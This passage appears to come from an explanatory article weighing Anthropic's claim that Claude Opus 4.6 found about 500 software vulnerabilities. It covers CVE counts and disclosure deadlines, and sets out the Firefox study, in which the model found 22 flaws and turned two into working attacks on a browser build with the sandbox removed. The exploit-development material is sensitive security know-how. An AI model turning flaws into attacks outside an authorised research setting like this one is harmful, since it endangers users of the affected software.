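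Discovery dates would be a better guide, since anything Claude found after 5 February can't have been among the 500. Anthropic shows a finding's discovery date once it has reported the finding, but the sealed document in the Ghostscript record doesn't include one. An early date also wouldn't show that a finding had passed the checks for the February total. Until a finding's disclosure window closes, its entry doesn't name the project.

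Outsiders can't learn much about the other findings by counting CVEs. In an early search, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, 40 of which credited its researchers. Both numbers are far below 500, but a CVE entry doesn't have to say who found the flaw, and most patched findings don't seem to get a CVE.

The age of the February findings is a better reason for concern. Anthropic said it had validated all of them by 5 February and begun reporting them. A flaw reported on 20 February would have reached its 90-day deadline on 21 May and the 135-day limit on 5 July. If Anthropic had reported most of the 500 by 20 February and kept to its policy, hundreds of names should have been public by the autumn. It may have sent many of the reports much later, because it tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch. Some may be among the overdue reports it mentioned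 in November, but Anthropic has not confirmed either explanation.

### Firefox, where the maintainer gave the ratings

The best evidence that Opus 4.6 can find severe flaws comes from Firefox, not from the 500. Anthropic's team chose the browser because it is complex, heavily tested and constantly exposed to untrusted web pages. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked the model to reproduce old Firefox flaws, and it often could. But its training data may have included descriptions of those flaws, so the researchers asked it to find new ones in the current version.

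Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox vulnerability after twenty minutes, in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. The bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after giving it back. An attacker who controls what is later stored in that block can sometimes control what the program does next. In two weeks, the model searched nearly 6,000 C++ files and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which the team says is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

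All 22 have CVE numbers. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148 and planned the rest for later releases. It told the team that small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested patches had made the reports easy to trust.

Mozilla could rate a flaw high even if no one had shown a working attack. The team spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 turn the flaws into attacks that could read and write files on the victim's computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded with two flaws, and only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code to a small part of the system. Most of the 14 flaws that Mozilla rated high therefore have no published attack either, so the lack of one for Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF is not a good reason to reject a high rating for their flaws.

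No maintainer's severity rating is available for the three February examples. The only public rating for any of them is Claude's own "high" for CGIF. Mozilla, which rated the Firefox flaws, knew which parts of the browser a web page can reach and had no obvious reason to exaggerate what Anthropic's model had found.

Memory corruption in a browser's JavaScript engine is almost always dangerous, because anyone with a website can send code to the browser. The danger from the three February flaws depends much more on how people use each program, so Mozilla's ratings can't replace the missing ones.
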